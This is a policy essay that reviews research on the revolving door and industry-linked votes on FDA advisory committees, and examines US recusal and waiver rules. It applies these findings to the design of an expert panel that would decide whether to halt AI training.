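Lucca and colleagues studied bank regulators on a larger scale but in less detail. They collected more than 35,000 CVs from a professional networking site. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer regulators should have left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, but more left. That fits the idea that companies pay for knowledge of the rules. It does not show whether the people who left had been strict, because a bank that has just received a harsh order may hire the one lenient examiner it met. Lucca and colleagues call their test somewhat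 naive.

They also did not measure whether regulators made rules more complicated in order to raise their own value. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2024) comes closer to measuring this. It reports that senior regulators with revolving-door careers regulate more, enforce more strictly and manage more complex rules. However, an agency with already complex rules may need to recruit people from industry to run it, so the complexity could have come first.

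The best-known figures on drug regulators come from Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, who looked at the later careers of 55 reviewers who had assessed cancer and blood drugs at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2001 and 2010. Mezher (2016), in *FDA and the Public Interest*, reports that 27 still worked at the agency and 15 had gone to work or consult for drug companies. Bien and Prasad could not trace eight others, so the number who moved to industry may be higher. They did not compare the reviewers' decisions, so their figures don't show whether those who moved had been lenient or tough on drug companies.

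### Which pattern an AI panel would follow

| Study | Decision | Later employer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Whether to grant a patent | Law firm acting for the applicant | More lenient |
| Cornaggia and colleagues | How to rate a company's credit | The company itself | More lenient |
| Miller and Curry | Whether to prosecute a company or let it avoid a conviction | Private law practice | More lenient |
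| deHaan and colleagues | How hard to press a case already filed | Law firm that specialises in SEC defence | Tougher |

Who does the hiring doesn't explain every result in the table, because the prosecutors also went to law firms and were lenient. That explanation assumes that a company wants a friendly judge, whereas a law firm that defends companies wants to hire a formidable opponent and may get more clients if the SEC is feared.

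The stage at which the official uses her discretion may explain more. The SEC study covers cases that were already public, when the other side's lawyers could see her work. Much of the prosecutors' leniency came through agreements not to prosecute, which belong to the earlier stage that the SEC data leave out. A patent examiner also has wide discretion, and few people scrutinize how she uses it, because applicants rarely complain when they get a patent. This explanation fits all four studies, but none of them tested it, and they differ in many other ways. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that the effects vary so much between agencies that no single rule would suit every agency.

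A capability determination combines both kinds of decision. A tester who gets a model to break into a well-defended network has done something public and impressive that other labs will notice, so she has a career reason to test hard. Deciding whether the results amount to "automating research" is closer to a patent examiner's work, because it leaves the panel wide discretion that outsiders can hardly check. Experts who hope for a lab job may therefore interpret results leniently even after testing hard.

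Two features of the AI industry push experts further towards leniency. Their future employer would often be the developer they are judging, as it was for the credit analysts. Labs have been growing quickly, which resembles the boom years when patent examiners were most generous. A halt might also reduce the number of jobs on offer, whereas a large SEC penalty probably creates work for defence lawyers.

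However, a halt law would create a market for people who can get models through the tests. The government's request that developers hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 has already begun to create one. An expert who hopes to work in that market has a reason to support strict and complicated testing, whatever she thinks of the danger. A law could make use of testers' wish to impress by requiring the panel to publish their names beside the abilities they uncovered. It is harder to see how a law could make cautious interpretation equally good for their careers.

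### Moves into and out of AI oversight

The best-known AI case is the removal of Collin Burns in April 2026, which concerned a past job. Burns had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before the US testing centre, then called CAISI, hired him as its director. The Washington Post, citing anonymous sources, reported that he started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the Post's explanation that officials were worried about his time at Anthropic. The company was then in a bitter dispute with the administration because it had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology.

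The Commerce Department, which houses the centre, described the change more blandly. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had chosen another director, Chris Fall, while Burns was still in the process of joining. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman praised the scientific leadership of Fall, who had been an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration. Fall resigned as director after three months.

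The two accounts differ on whether Burns had begun the job and on who made the decision. Both could be partly true if the White House told the department to find someone else. The department gave no reason for the change. According to MeriTalk's summary of the Post's report, which relied on anonymous sources, the White House acted after it realised Burns had worked for Anthropic. If so, the people who hired him either did not mention his most recent employer or did not expect objections to it.

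A former Anthropic researcher might well favour Anthropic, or be too hard on its rivals, so there was a conflict of interest. The usual remedy would have been to recuse him from decisions about the company, perhaps leaving them to a deputy. There is no public sign that anyone considered this. If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because he came from a company the president's staff disliked, and a former employee of a friendlier lab might have kept it. The episode shows that political pressure can decide who judges AI. How Burns would have judged it is unknown, because he lost the job before he had time to judge anything.

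It probably also made recruitment harder. A lab researcher considering joining the centre now has to ask whether her employer will still be in favour by the time she starts. People with no lab experience and people from companies on good terms with the White House are the least likely to worry.

Several officials have moved in the opposite direction. Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, as the centre was called when it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. She left in early 2025 and within months joined Anthropic to lead its work on socially beneficial uses of AI. Paul Christiano, whose seat on the board of OpenAI's foundation caused the dispute over METR, has moved both ways. He worked at OpenAI, founded the organisation from which METR split off, and became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024. Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's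 institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025.

Senior staff have also moved from other parts of the American government. The Revolving Door Project (2026), a campaign group, has counted more than 100 former senior Biden administration officials who went to AI industry companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. But Amazon and Meta employ many people for reasons unrelated to frontier AI, and most of these officials probably never judged a model.

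Moves from labs to evaluators attract less criticism. In September 2026 researchers left Anthropic and Google DeepMind for METR. Someone who makes that move gives up any further grants of lab shares, which suggests she cares about the work. She may still be loyal to former colleagues or hope to return to a lab in a few years.

These cases show that people move between companies and the bodies that judge them, as Bien and Prasad's figures did for the FDA, but they don't show that any decision was biased. To repeat the patent study, researchers would need hundreds of capability determinations, the names of the experts who made each one, and those experts' later jobs, but only a handful of labs and a few dozen models exist. A testing body could at least start recording now who tested each model, what they concluded, and where they worked afterwards.

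Former testers could also damage the tests without ever having been biased. Companies value officials for what they know. Emery and Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* examined the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate jobs and found that firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a recent regulator. It attributed this to the regulators' knowledge and found little evidence of favours in return for jobs. Even so, such appointments raised the cost of contracts by 30 billion dollars, according to ProMarket. A tester who joins a lab knows roughly what the government does and doesn't look for. She could help the lab train its next model to score below the threshold, and might believe she was only making it safer.

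### What cooling-off periods can do

A cooling-off period is a required wait between judging a company and working for it. The American federal rules that go by this name are weaker, because Section 207 of Title 18 of the US Code mostly restricts contact with the government rather than employment. A former official may never represent a company before the government in a specific case, such as a contract or an investigation, that she worked on personally and substantially. A former senior official must also wait one year before contacting her old agency to influence it on any matter, and during that year she may not represent or advise foreign entities.

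Neither rule stops her from joining the company she judged. When the SEC's head of enforcement, Robert Khuzami, moved to a large law firm, he could not appear before the SEC for a year. But POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* noted that he could still give his new colleagues valuable advice behind the scenes. A lab would want that kind of advice from a former tester. The one-year ban also covers only the official's own agency. Shaw (2026) found that a White House liaison to the Senate left in February 2026 and was lobbying senators for a German utility by the summer. Some earlier presidents imposed stricter limits through an ethics pledge, but President Trump declined to issue one in his second term.

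The one-year ban would not cover most of the people who judge AI models. It applies only to officials whose basic salary is at least 86.5% of a rate set for senior political appointees, a threshold that is currently a little under $200,000. Supplements for expensive cities do not count, so most of CAISI's technical staff probably earn too little to trigger it. The ban also exempts temporary experts who served fewer than 60 days in their final year, such as members of a panel that met for three weeks.

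Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, obtained the employment records of 22 million federal workers and found unusual numbers of them just below the salary line in 35 agencies. About 31% of the regulators in those agencies appeared to keep their job options open by turning down promotions or accepting smaller rises, which lowered their pay by $11,000 on average. SEC staff were exempt from the ban until 2013 and clustered below the line only after the exemption ended, which suggests that the ban caused the clustering. PoliSciData reports that Elisa Wirsching found similar pay adjustments in Congress.

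This is strong evidence that officials think about outside jobs while they are still in government and see even a weak ban as a burden. The evidence on how they regulate is weaker. Agencies with the clustering had 51% fewer paperwork rules, and the rules they did have cost companies less. Kalmenovitz and colleagues interpret this as leniency but acknowledge that these agencies differ from others in many ways. An agency may have few paperwork rules because it does a different job.

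Kalmenovitz and colleagues modelled officials' career choices to estimate whether such bans deter good recruits. In their July 2023 version, abolishing the restrictions would raise recruitment by only 0.1% and leniency by 1.3%. In another version, described by Drexel LeBow, leniency would rise by almost 3%, and tightening the rules would reduce the supply of recruits by only 0.14%. Both versions imply that bans drive few people away, but the estimates of leniency depend heavily on the details of the model.

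That conclusion may not carry over to AI. The model averages across the whole federal government, where most employees have many possible employers and modest outside offers. An AI tester's skills are worth most to a few labs, which might pay her several times her government salary. A ban on working for any lab would therefore cost her a lot of money, while a ban on contacting the government would hardly affect her. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that even for patent examiners, a ban on working for the firms could discourage talented people from applying and remove one reason for examiners to work hard.

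If the official in the earlier example had to wait a year before joining any lab, she would have three years of higher pay instead of four. Her loss from annoying developer A would fall from 300,000 dollars to 225,000, and her gain from impressing its rivals would fall from 200,000 to 150,000. The ban would therefore weaken both her reason to be lenient and her reason to test thoroughly by a quarter. A ban on joining only the developer she had judged would be better targeted, but the field is so small that she may have judged every developer.

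The European Medicines Agency uses a more flexible rule. According to Mezher, former staff must report any new job for two years, and the agency's director can forbid work related to what they did in their last three years there. An AI body could similarly forbid former testers to help a lab prepare for the tests they once ran, while leaving them free to do other research. This would be hard to enforce because nobody outside the lab could see what advice they gave.

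A government that wants a complete break could pay panel members a lab-sized salary for a year after their last decision if they agree not to work for any frontier developer during that time. Paying ten members 1 million dollars each would cost as much as CAISSI's entire annual budget. That seems expensive for a testing centre but cheap compared with the sums that would depend on a halt finding, and it would let people take the job without being rich or unusually self-sacrificing.

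## How industry-linked members vote on advisory committees

A halt panel would have to answer a technical question with a yes or a no while a company waited for the result. Outside experts on the FDA's advisory committees have done this for decades, voting on drugs that may each earn their maker a billion dollars a year. Their votes are the best record of how people with industry ties decide. Members vote in public under their own names and declare at least some of their financial ties beforehand, so researchers can compare members with and without ties who judged the same drug on the same day, after hearing the same evidence.

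### From the question to the decision

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. Agency staff decide each meeting's topic and the expertise it needs. Standing members serve for up to four years, and the agency can add temporary members for a single meeting. In *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009) found that an average of 12.4 members attended each meeting about a particular product, 5.2 of them temporary. The FDA therefore picks about two-fifths of a typical panel after it knows whose product the panel will judge.

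Before the meeting, members fill in a confidential form listing investments, contracts, grants and other interests linked to the topic, including those of a spouse or dependent child. FDA staff then either recuse anyone with a conflict or grant them a waiver. The agency sent 496 invitations for 17 meetings held between 2018 and 2025 by the committees that review opioid painkillers. These led to 15 recusals and one waiver.

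At an FDA advisory committee meeting, an official first reads a statement about conflicts of interest. The company and FDA scientists present the trial results, members of the public speak, and the committee discusses the FDA's questions, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Members all vote at the same time, then see each other's votes and explain their own. The FDA makes the final decision. BioWorld reported that the agency followed its committee's recommendation after 78% of 376 votes between 2008 and 2015, and did so more often when members had largely agreed.

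In 2023 the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, said that people should put less emphasis on the outcome of advisory committee votes. The consumer group CSPI (2024) told the agency that voting forces a committee to make the same decision the FDA has to make. Votes also give outsiders a result they can analyze. If a committee published only a summary of its discussion, nobody could work out how members with industry ties had affected the result.

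### Votes by members with ties

The most notorious of these meetings took place in 2005, when a panel considered three painkillers, Vioxx, Bextra and Celebrex, that were suspected of causing heart attacks. Ten members had ties to the companies. They voted 9 to 1 both to keep Bextra on sale and to let Vioxx return to the market. The full panel backed Bextra by 17 to 13 and Vioxx by 17 to 15. Without those ten members, Columbia Journalism Review reported, the panel would have voted 12 to 8 against Bextra and 14 to 8 against Vioxx.

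Reporters tend to focus on meetings that seem to have gone wrong, so one such case is weak evidence about the rest. In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006) reviewed the transcripts of all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. At least one voter declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of appearances by members and others ended in a recusal. Seventy-six meetings included a yes-or-no vote on a particular product, and the researchers took one question from each.

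Without the members who had ties, the vote margin would have been less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and unchanged at 4. The outcome would not have changed for any drug.

The 31 meetings are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. If a panel votes 12 to 0 for a drug, excluding the votes of three members with ties shrinks the margin from 12 to 9, even though those three voted like everyone else. Up to half of the panel votes in this test were unanimously in the drug's favour.

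A better test leaves out unanimous meetings and compares members who attended the same meeting. Lurie and colleagues found that members with any industry tie were 1.10 times as likely as the others to vote for the drug, so if 60% of the others voted yes, 66% of the linked members would. The researchers called this a weak association but argued that nobody would tolerate such a bias in a jury.

Members with ties to the sponsor (the company that makes the drug) showed no clear bias, while members with ties to its competitors were 1.20 times as likely to support the drug. The FDA objected that the competitor-linked members had voted against their own financial interests, so it made no sense to combine the two groups. Lurie and colleagues suggested that taking money from any drug company might indicate a friendly attitude toward the whole industry. Only 11 usable meetings included a member with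 a tie to the sponsor, far too few to detect a modest bias.

The FDA then paid for a larger study by Ackerley and colleagues, which added vaccines, medical devices and later years. It covered 172 meetings, including 74 of the original 76. Removing members with ties would have changed 7 of 139 outcomes, but six of those changes were to or from an even split. The only full reversal was a 9 to 6 vote in 2007 that the benefits of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, would exceed its risks in young children. Removing members with ties to competitors of FluMist's maker would have turned that yes into a no, so at least four of the nine people who voted yes must have had such ties.

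Ackerley and colleagues set aside the unanimous votes and removed members with ties to the sponsor from the rest. The margin became less favourable at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18, about what chance would produce. They found no evidence that a financial interest increased votes in its favour.

The largest study, Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), covered 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It reached a different conclusion, partly because it sorted members differently. Ackerley and colleagues, following Lurie's method, had counted members with ties to both the sponsor and a competitor in both groups. Pham-Kanter separated these members from those with ties to the sponsor alone.

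| Member's tie | Lurie and colleagues | Ackerley and colleagues | Pham-Kanter |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.49 (sponsor alone) |
| To a competitor | 1.20 | 1.13 | No detectable difference |
| To both | Counted in both rows above | Counted in both rows above | 1.16 |

A figure above 1 means that members with the tie favoured the product more than members without the tie. Only the 1.20 and the 1.49 are statistically significant. The first two columns compare chances and the third compares odds, which are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. If a member with no ties had a 60% chance of voting yes (odds of 1.5), a member with ties only to the sponsor would have a 69% chance (odds of about 2.2). Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, has since put the difference at about 10 percentage points, according to AJMC.

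Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had almost five times the odds of voting for its drug, which would raise a 60% chance of a favourable vote to 88%. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) also reports that shareholders and paid speakers tended to favour the sponsor if they had no ties to its rivals. Experts who had taken speaking or similar fees from both the sponsor and its rivals were less likely to support the drug than members with no ties. Advisory boards are not among the six most common ties it lists, so the fivefold figure probably comes from a small number of people.

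An expert whom several companies want to hire risks little by annoying one of them. Someone who advises a single company has more to lose, and has probably spent many hours hearing its scientists explain why the drug works. Kwak's account of cultural capture would predict that such a person would favor the company even if the fee were trivial.

### Testing whether linked members judge better

A lean towards approval is harmful only if it leads to worse decisions. In *FDA Advisory Committees*, Golec and Cooper (2015) tried to judge which votes were right by comparing more than 5,700 of them with the FDA's final decisions and with how the sponsor's share price reacted. Members with conflicts were around 40% less likely than others to oppose a drug that the FDA went on to approve. When votes were judged by share prices instead, the two groups did equally well.

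Agreement with the FDA's decisions is a doubtful test of a member's accuracy. A member who always voted yes would never oppose an approval, although Golec and Cooper found no sign that linked members voted yes more often overall. The FDA may also lean toward approval. Kanter, commenting on a later study of how often the agency follows its committees, wrote that it "appears to have been looking for reasons to approve drugs", according to RAPS. If so, members who were also looking for reasons to approve would seem unusually accurate.

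The same two economists, Cooper and Golec, later found in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) that the answer depends on how a conflict is defined. Members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but those with conflicts under a broader definition were significantly less likely to. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than their finances did. They also found that after Congress effectively excluded industry-linked members, the committees' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose.

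Several of these researchers worked for organisations with a stake in the answer. Lurie belonged to Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over poor disclosure, and his team found a bias. Ackerley's team worked under contract to the FDA and found none. Golec and Cooper published their 2015 report through an institute whose overseers included a lawyer from Pfizer, and they found that industry-linked members might be better judges. These ties do not discredit any of the researchers. Public Citizen gave its data to the FDA's contractor, which largely reproduced its results. But readers who worry about industry-linked experts have the same reason to check who funded the research on them.

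### Money that arrives after the vote

All of these studies looked at ties that members had declared by the time of the meeting. Charles Piller's investigation for Science (2018) examined what drug companies later paid 107 physicians who had voted on 28 drugs approved between 2008 and 2014, using a federal database of payments from 2013 to 2016. Forty had received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of drugs their panels had backed or from competing firms. They included 26 who had received more than $100,000 and seven who had received more than $1 million.

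One of the drugs was Brilinta, which prevents blood clots. A panel voted 7 to 1 to support it in 2010, and the FDA mentioned no conflicts among the voters. All four physicians on the panel later received travel money, advisory fees or research support from its maker, AstraZeneca, or from rival companies. One of them told Science that the prospect of such money had not influenced him, but he agreed that it could bias people.

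The investigation does not show that companies rewarded favorable votes. It covered only approved drugs and did not compare payments to members who voted yes with payments to those who voted no. Leading heart specialists also attract consulting work whether or not they have served on a panel. Many advisers received little or nothing. In a group of 118, which included 11 government scientists, 34 took no money.

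Science's findings about the FDA's checks are more damaging. For the 17 physicians who earned the most after their votes, Science read the disclosures in articles they had published near the time of the meetings. Eleven had disclosed support from competitors, and five of those eleven had also disclosed support from the maker of a drug under review. The FDA had not publicly noted any of these ties and had issued no waivers. It may have known about the payments and judged them irrelevant, but it would not discuss individual cases.

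Missing disclosures also distort the voting studies, because some linked members are counted as unlinked. Suppose 70% of linked members vote yes and 60% of unlinked members do. If a third of the members counted as unlinked have undeclared ties, about 63% of that group will vote yes, and the study will find a difference of about 7 points instead of 10.

### Opinions in print and in testimony

Industry ties are much more strongly associated with what experts write. Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia, became controversial after an analysis of small trials linked it to heart attacks. In *Association between industry affiliation and position on cardiovascular risk with rosiglitazone*, Wang and colleagues (2010) collected articles that commented on that analysis or on a large trial that followed. Public Citizen notes that the two reviewers who read the articles did not know the authors'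 ties, so those ties could not affect how they classified each opinion.

*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* summarises a finding that authors who favoured the drug were 4.3 times as likely as its critics to have financial conflicts, particularly with its manufacturer. The review also describes a study of research on sugary drinks, in which authors with industry ties were five times as likely to report no link with weight gain.

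Financial ties to a competitor were associated with less favourable views of a drug. The Independent's *Scientists' financial conflicts of interest may skew drug debate* reported that 25 of the 29 articles that strongly recommended replacing Avandia with Actos, a drug associated with Eli Lilly, were by authors with financial links to Lilly. *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones*, a study of clinical trials of the same two drugs, found less favourable results when a competitor had sponsored the trial.

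*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies covering 1997 to 2022. The evidence linking members' financial conflicts to their votes was mixed, and some studies found no significant association. But public speakers with financial conflicts consistently had three to six times the odds of supporting the product, compared with speakers without them. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which sponsors had flown a speaker to the meeting.

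The difference probably comes from how people end up expressing a view. Someone with a strong opinion is more likely to write an article or accept a free flight to Washington to testify, and companies can encourage the people whose opinions they like. A committee member has to vote regardless of her opinion, after the FDA has screened her and colleagues have questioned her reasoning. A halt panel could therefore have members with few conflicts and still hear very one-sided testimony.

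Even members meant to represent the public may have indirect ties to industry. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to representatives who are active in groups funded by drug companies.

### Why ties and votes may go together

None of this research shows how a particular member would have voted without the money. A company that needs an advisory board will invite experts who already think well of its drug. If they later vote for it, they may be acting on an opinion they held before the tie began. This explanation fits the fivefold figure for advisory boards particularly well, and Pham-Kanter's method cannot rule it out.

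Lurie and colleagues compared members at the same meeting, so that linked members wouldn't look lenient simply because they happened to judge better drugs. But members at the same meeting can still differ in expertise and experience. A cardiologist who has run ten company trials may be more tolerant of side effects than a statistician who has run none, because she has seen patients die without treatment. To help account for such differences, Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, collected data on members' degrees, ages, areas of expertise and scientific contributions. An earlier description of that work (2016) sets out a model that estimates each member's skill separately from any bias due to financial ties.

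The best evidence would come from following the same experts before and after they formed a tie to a company. Even then, a change of mind about the company's work might explain both the new tie and the new votes. The patent study described earlier had an advantage because applications reached examiners roughly at random, whereas the FDA deliberately picks experts who know the drug.

Screening, by contrast, makes ties look safer than they are. When Lurie and colleagues wrote, the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company, so the voting records mostly cover fairly small ties. Ackerley and colleagues found that 83% of the consulting arrangements they recorded were worth $10,000 or less, and about 1% of the investments exceeded $100,000.

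### When members follow each other

Until 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud, one after another, and gave their reasons as they went. Those who voted late already knew how most of their colleagues had voted. The FDA worried that they would follow the first few speakers, so it switched to simultaneous voting. The votes remained public, and *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) connects this partly with the widespread suspicion that experts collude with drug companies.

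It can be sensible for a committee member to follow her colleagues' votes. Suppose she needs to be at least 50% sure that a drug deserves approval, and her own reading of the data makes her 40% sure. Two respected colleagues then vote yes. If she treats each vote as evidence that raises the odds by half, her odds rise from 2:3 to 3:2, so she is now 60% sure and also votes yes. The next member sees three votes in favour and may not realise that the third added no new information.

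The change in voting procedure allowed economists to estimate how often members followed earlier votes. *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (Newham and Midjord, 2018) uses more than ten thousand votes cast under the two systems. Its model distinguishes "expressive" members, who vote on their own reading of the evidence, from "herd" members, who also take account of earlier votes. Members voting simultaneously have no earlier votes to follow, so their votes serve as a baseline.

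*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019), a later version of the paper, estimates that about half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that they did so in about 9% of sequential votes, or roughly one vote per meeting on a panel of 12. These figures depend on the model being right, because nobody can observe a member's private opinion directly.

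*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers a different explanation of what changed, based on transcripts of 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016. The share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from about 45% to 26% after the switch in voting system, but members also covered a wider range of topics, put more of their questions to each other and shared the speaking time more equally. The voting system itself had no clear effect on unanimity once the analysis allowed for the wider range of topics.

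They think members who can no longer wait to hear their colleagues' votes have to find out beforehand what those colleagues know. Drugs that committees recommended under the new system were also less likely to be withdrawn later or to need a serious new safety warning. Congress restricted the use of linked members in the same year, so different membership might account for part of the improvement. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024) supports the emphasis on discussion, finding that deliberation made the committees' decisions significantly more accurate, while changes to the rules or membership did not always help.

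Herding could also have hidden bias in the older voting data. If a linked member votes first and two unlinked members follow her, all three votes look the same, and comparing the groups shows no difference. Members voted sequentially at every meeting in Lurie's sample. Lurie and colleagues anticipated this problem and tested whether panels with more linked members approved more drugs. They found no relationship, but with only 76 meetings, they could easily have missed a small one.

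### From drug panels to a halt panel

A modest personal bias seldom changes a decision if few members have it. Suppose 11 experts are judging a borderline AI model, and each is equally likely to vote for or against a halt, independently of the others. The panel has a 50% chance of voting for a halt. If one member has an industry tie that makes her 10 points less likely to support a halt, about the size of the effect Kanter reports, the chance falls only to about 47.5%, because her vote matters only if the other ten are evenly split. If all 11 members have such a tie, the chance falls to about 25%.

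Drug committees usually have few members with industry links. At the median meeting in Pham-Kanter's data, about 13% of participants reported a conflict. A government can keep that proportion low when it can choose from thousands of cardiologists, but it would have far fewer experts to choose from for a panel on automated AI research. Excluding linked members rarely changed an FDA vote, but that gives little reassurance about an AI panel, where linked members could hold a larger share of the seats.

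Most of the other differences also suggest that bias would be stronger on a halt panel. Its members' ties could be far larger, since the FDA data include hardly anyone with more than $100,000 at stake, and a former lab employee may own shares worth millions. The former employee's tie is also likely to be with one company, and Pham-Kanter found a bias for ties of that kind. An evaluator who works for every lab is more like the FDA members with ties to several firms, who showed no bias. But those firms were rivals, and one company's approval could hurt another. If a halt finding would stop every lab, ties to several of them would all bias the evaluator against it.

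A drug panel also has firmer evidence to judge. The company has run trials under rules set before anyone knew the results, and members can compare the number of heart attacks in two groups of patients. A panel deciding whether a model "automates" research would have no settled measure, so members' personal leanings could affect the answer more. The rosiglitazone dispute shows how far experts can diverge when they interpret the same evidence.

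A new drug also stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so a panel's hesitation works against the company, but hesitation would help an AI developer that may keep training until experts find danger. FDA scientists review the evidence themselves and sometimes overrule the committee, while a law for halting AI training might make the panel's finding final.

Members can also face pressure in the other direction, such as fear of blame for clearing a catastrophic model, or a reputation built on warnings about AI. The drug studies measured financial ties, so they don't show how strongly these pressures would affect a vote. It is also unclear what a member with shares in a rival lab would do, since ties to competitors did not push FDA members to vote against a drug but were associated with harsher opinions in print.

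Simultaneous voting should carry over easily to a halt panel, since people can follow a confident colleague whatever they are judging. The panel would also be small, its members would know each other well, and junior members might hesitate to contradict the person who had trained them. The chair could collect every vote before revealing any.

A halt panel could not check its votes for bias afterwards in the same way, because Pham-Kanter needed nearly 16,000 votes to find a lean of about 10 points, and the panel may vote only once in several years. It could get more information from each decision by asking members to write down the probability that the model had crossed the threshold, once before the discussion and again just before the vote. If the linked members started at 20% and everyone else at 60%, the panel would at least know to investigate the difference.

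## Recusal, disclosure and divestment rules

Suppose a government wants to appoint an AI researcher to a panel that will decide whether company A's new model can automate AI research. She left A 14 months ago and still owns vested shares in it, which have no public market. Her husband works for a rival, company B. She is discussing a job with company C, another frontier developer. A non-profit pays her salary, and its main donor owns shares in A. Real people in the field have ties like these, and whether she may vote depends on whose rules apply.

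### What American law would do with her

The main American rule is a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208. It forbids federal officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if they know that it would directly and predictably affect their finances. The rule also covers the financial interests of an official's spouse, minor children and employer, and of any company with which the official is negotiating for a job. Giving advice counts as taking part, even if someone else signs the decision. A breach carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it was wilful.

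Her shares in A therefore bar her from judging A's model. Under the Office of Government Ethics' detailed rules, in Part 2640 of Title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, an official may own up to $15,000 of shares in the companies that are parties to a case and still take part. This exemption covers only publicly traded shares, so a member could judge a listed developer's model while holding $14,000 of its stock, but could not judge A's model while holding $100 of stock in A.

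Her old job doesn't bar her, because Section 208 does not cover past employers. A separate impartiality rule, 5 CFR 2635.502, covers any organisation an official worked for within the last year, and she is two months past that limit. A companion rule lasts two years, but it applies only if the old employer made her an unusual payment of more than $10,000 after learning that she might enter government. If A had let her keep some unvested shares as a parting gift after learning about the panel, that rule would probably apply.

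Her husband's job at B is harder to classify, because B is not a party to a case about A's model. Any shares he owns in B count as hers, so an ethics official would have to decide whether a halt at A would directly and predictably raise B's value. If the two companies compete for the same customers, it probably would, and she would be barred. His salary matters only if the finding would affect his pay or his job. If the panel later judged B's model, the impartiality rule would also apply, because his employer would then be a party.

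The talks with C raise the same question about C's finances. The ethics rules treat an official as seeking employment once she has sent a CV or answered an approach with anything other than a refusal, so even early talks count. If a finding against A would set a precedent for a similar model at C, she should recuse herself.

American law hardly covers conflicts of interest that arise from the donor to an expert's non-profit employer. The non-profit's own financial interests are treated as hers while it employs her, but its donor's shares are not. She would have to name her employer on her disclosure form, but not its funders. She could raise the matter herself under the impartiality rule's catch-all, which covers circumstances in which a reasonable person would question her fairness. In practice, this depends on her noticing the problem, or on an ethics official who knows the field.

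All this assumes that she is a special government employee, someone the government expects to employ for no more than 130 days in a year. Section 208 applies to special employees almost in full, but an exemption lets those on advisory committees take part in general matters that affect their outside employer only as one of a class. She could therefore advise on a threshold for all developers despite her talks with C. But the exemption does not cover shares, so her stake in A would still bar her from doing so.

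A government could avoid the whole system by appointing her as a representative. Some advisory committees include representatives, who speak for an outside group such as an industry or a union. They are not government employees, so Section 208 does not apply to them and they need not file the usual disclosures. In 2004 the GAO, Congress's auditor, found that some agencies were giving this status to members they wanted independent expert advice from. A halt law could prevent this by treating every voting member as a government employee under the conflict-of-interest and disclosure rules.

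### Waivers, and the case of David Sacks

The person who appointed an official can waive Section 208 for her on two grounds. The first is that her interest is "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect the integrity of her work, which would be hard to argue for shares worth $13 million. The second applies to special employees on advisory committees, and requires only that the need for their services outweigh the potential conflict. The field has so few experts that almost anyone useful could meet this requirement.

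The second ground might not be available for a halt panel. The federal law on advisory committees covers bodies that give advice, and a panel whose findings bound a developer would do more than advise. Unless Congress extended this easier test to the panel, the government would have only the harder one, and might be tempted to apply it too loosely.

The best-known use of waivers in AI policy shows how loosely the harder test can already be applied. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 as a special government employee and kept his role at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. The White House counsel gave him two waivers that year on the first ground, one in March covering cryptocurrency and a second covering AI. According to the March waiver, Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of investments in digital assets, of which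 $85 million was his own.

The case for the waivers is that Sacks had sold substantial investments and that those he kept were a small part of his fortune. The ethics rules allow officials to weigh an interest against a person's total assets. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict and said that government service had cost him money. The administration also wanted someone who knew the industry, and successful technology investors usually have holdings in it.

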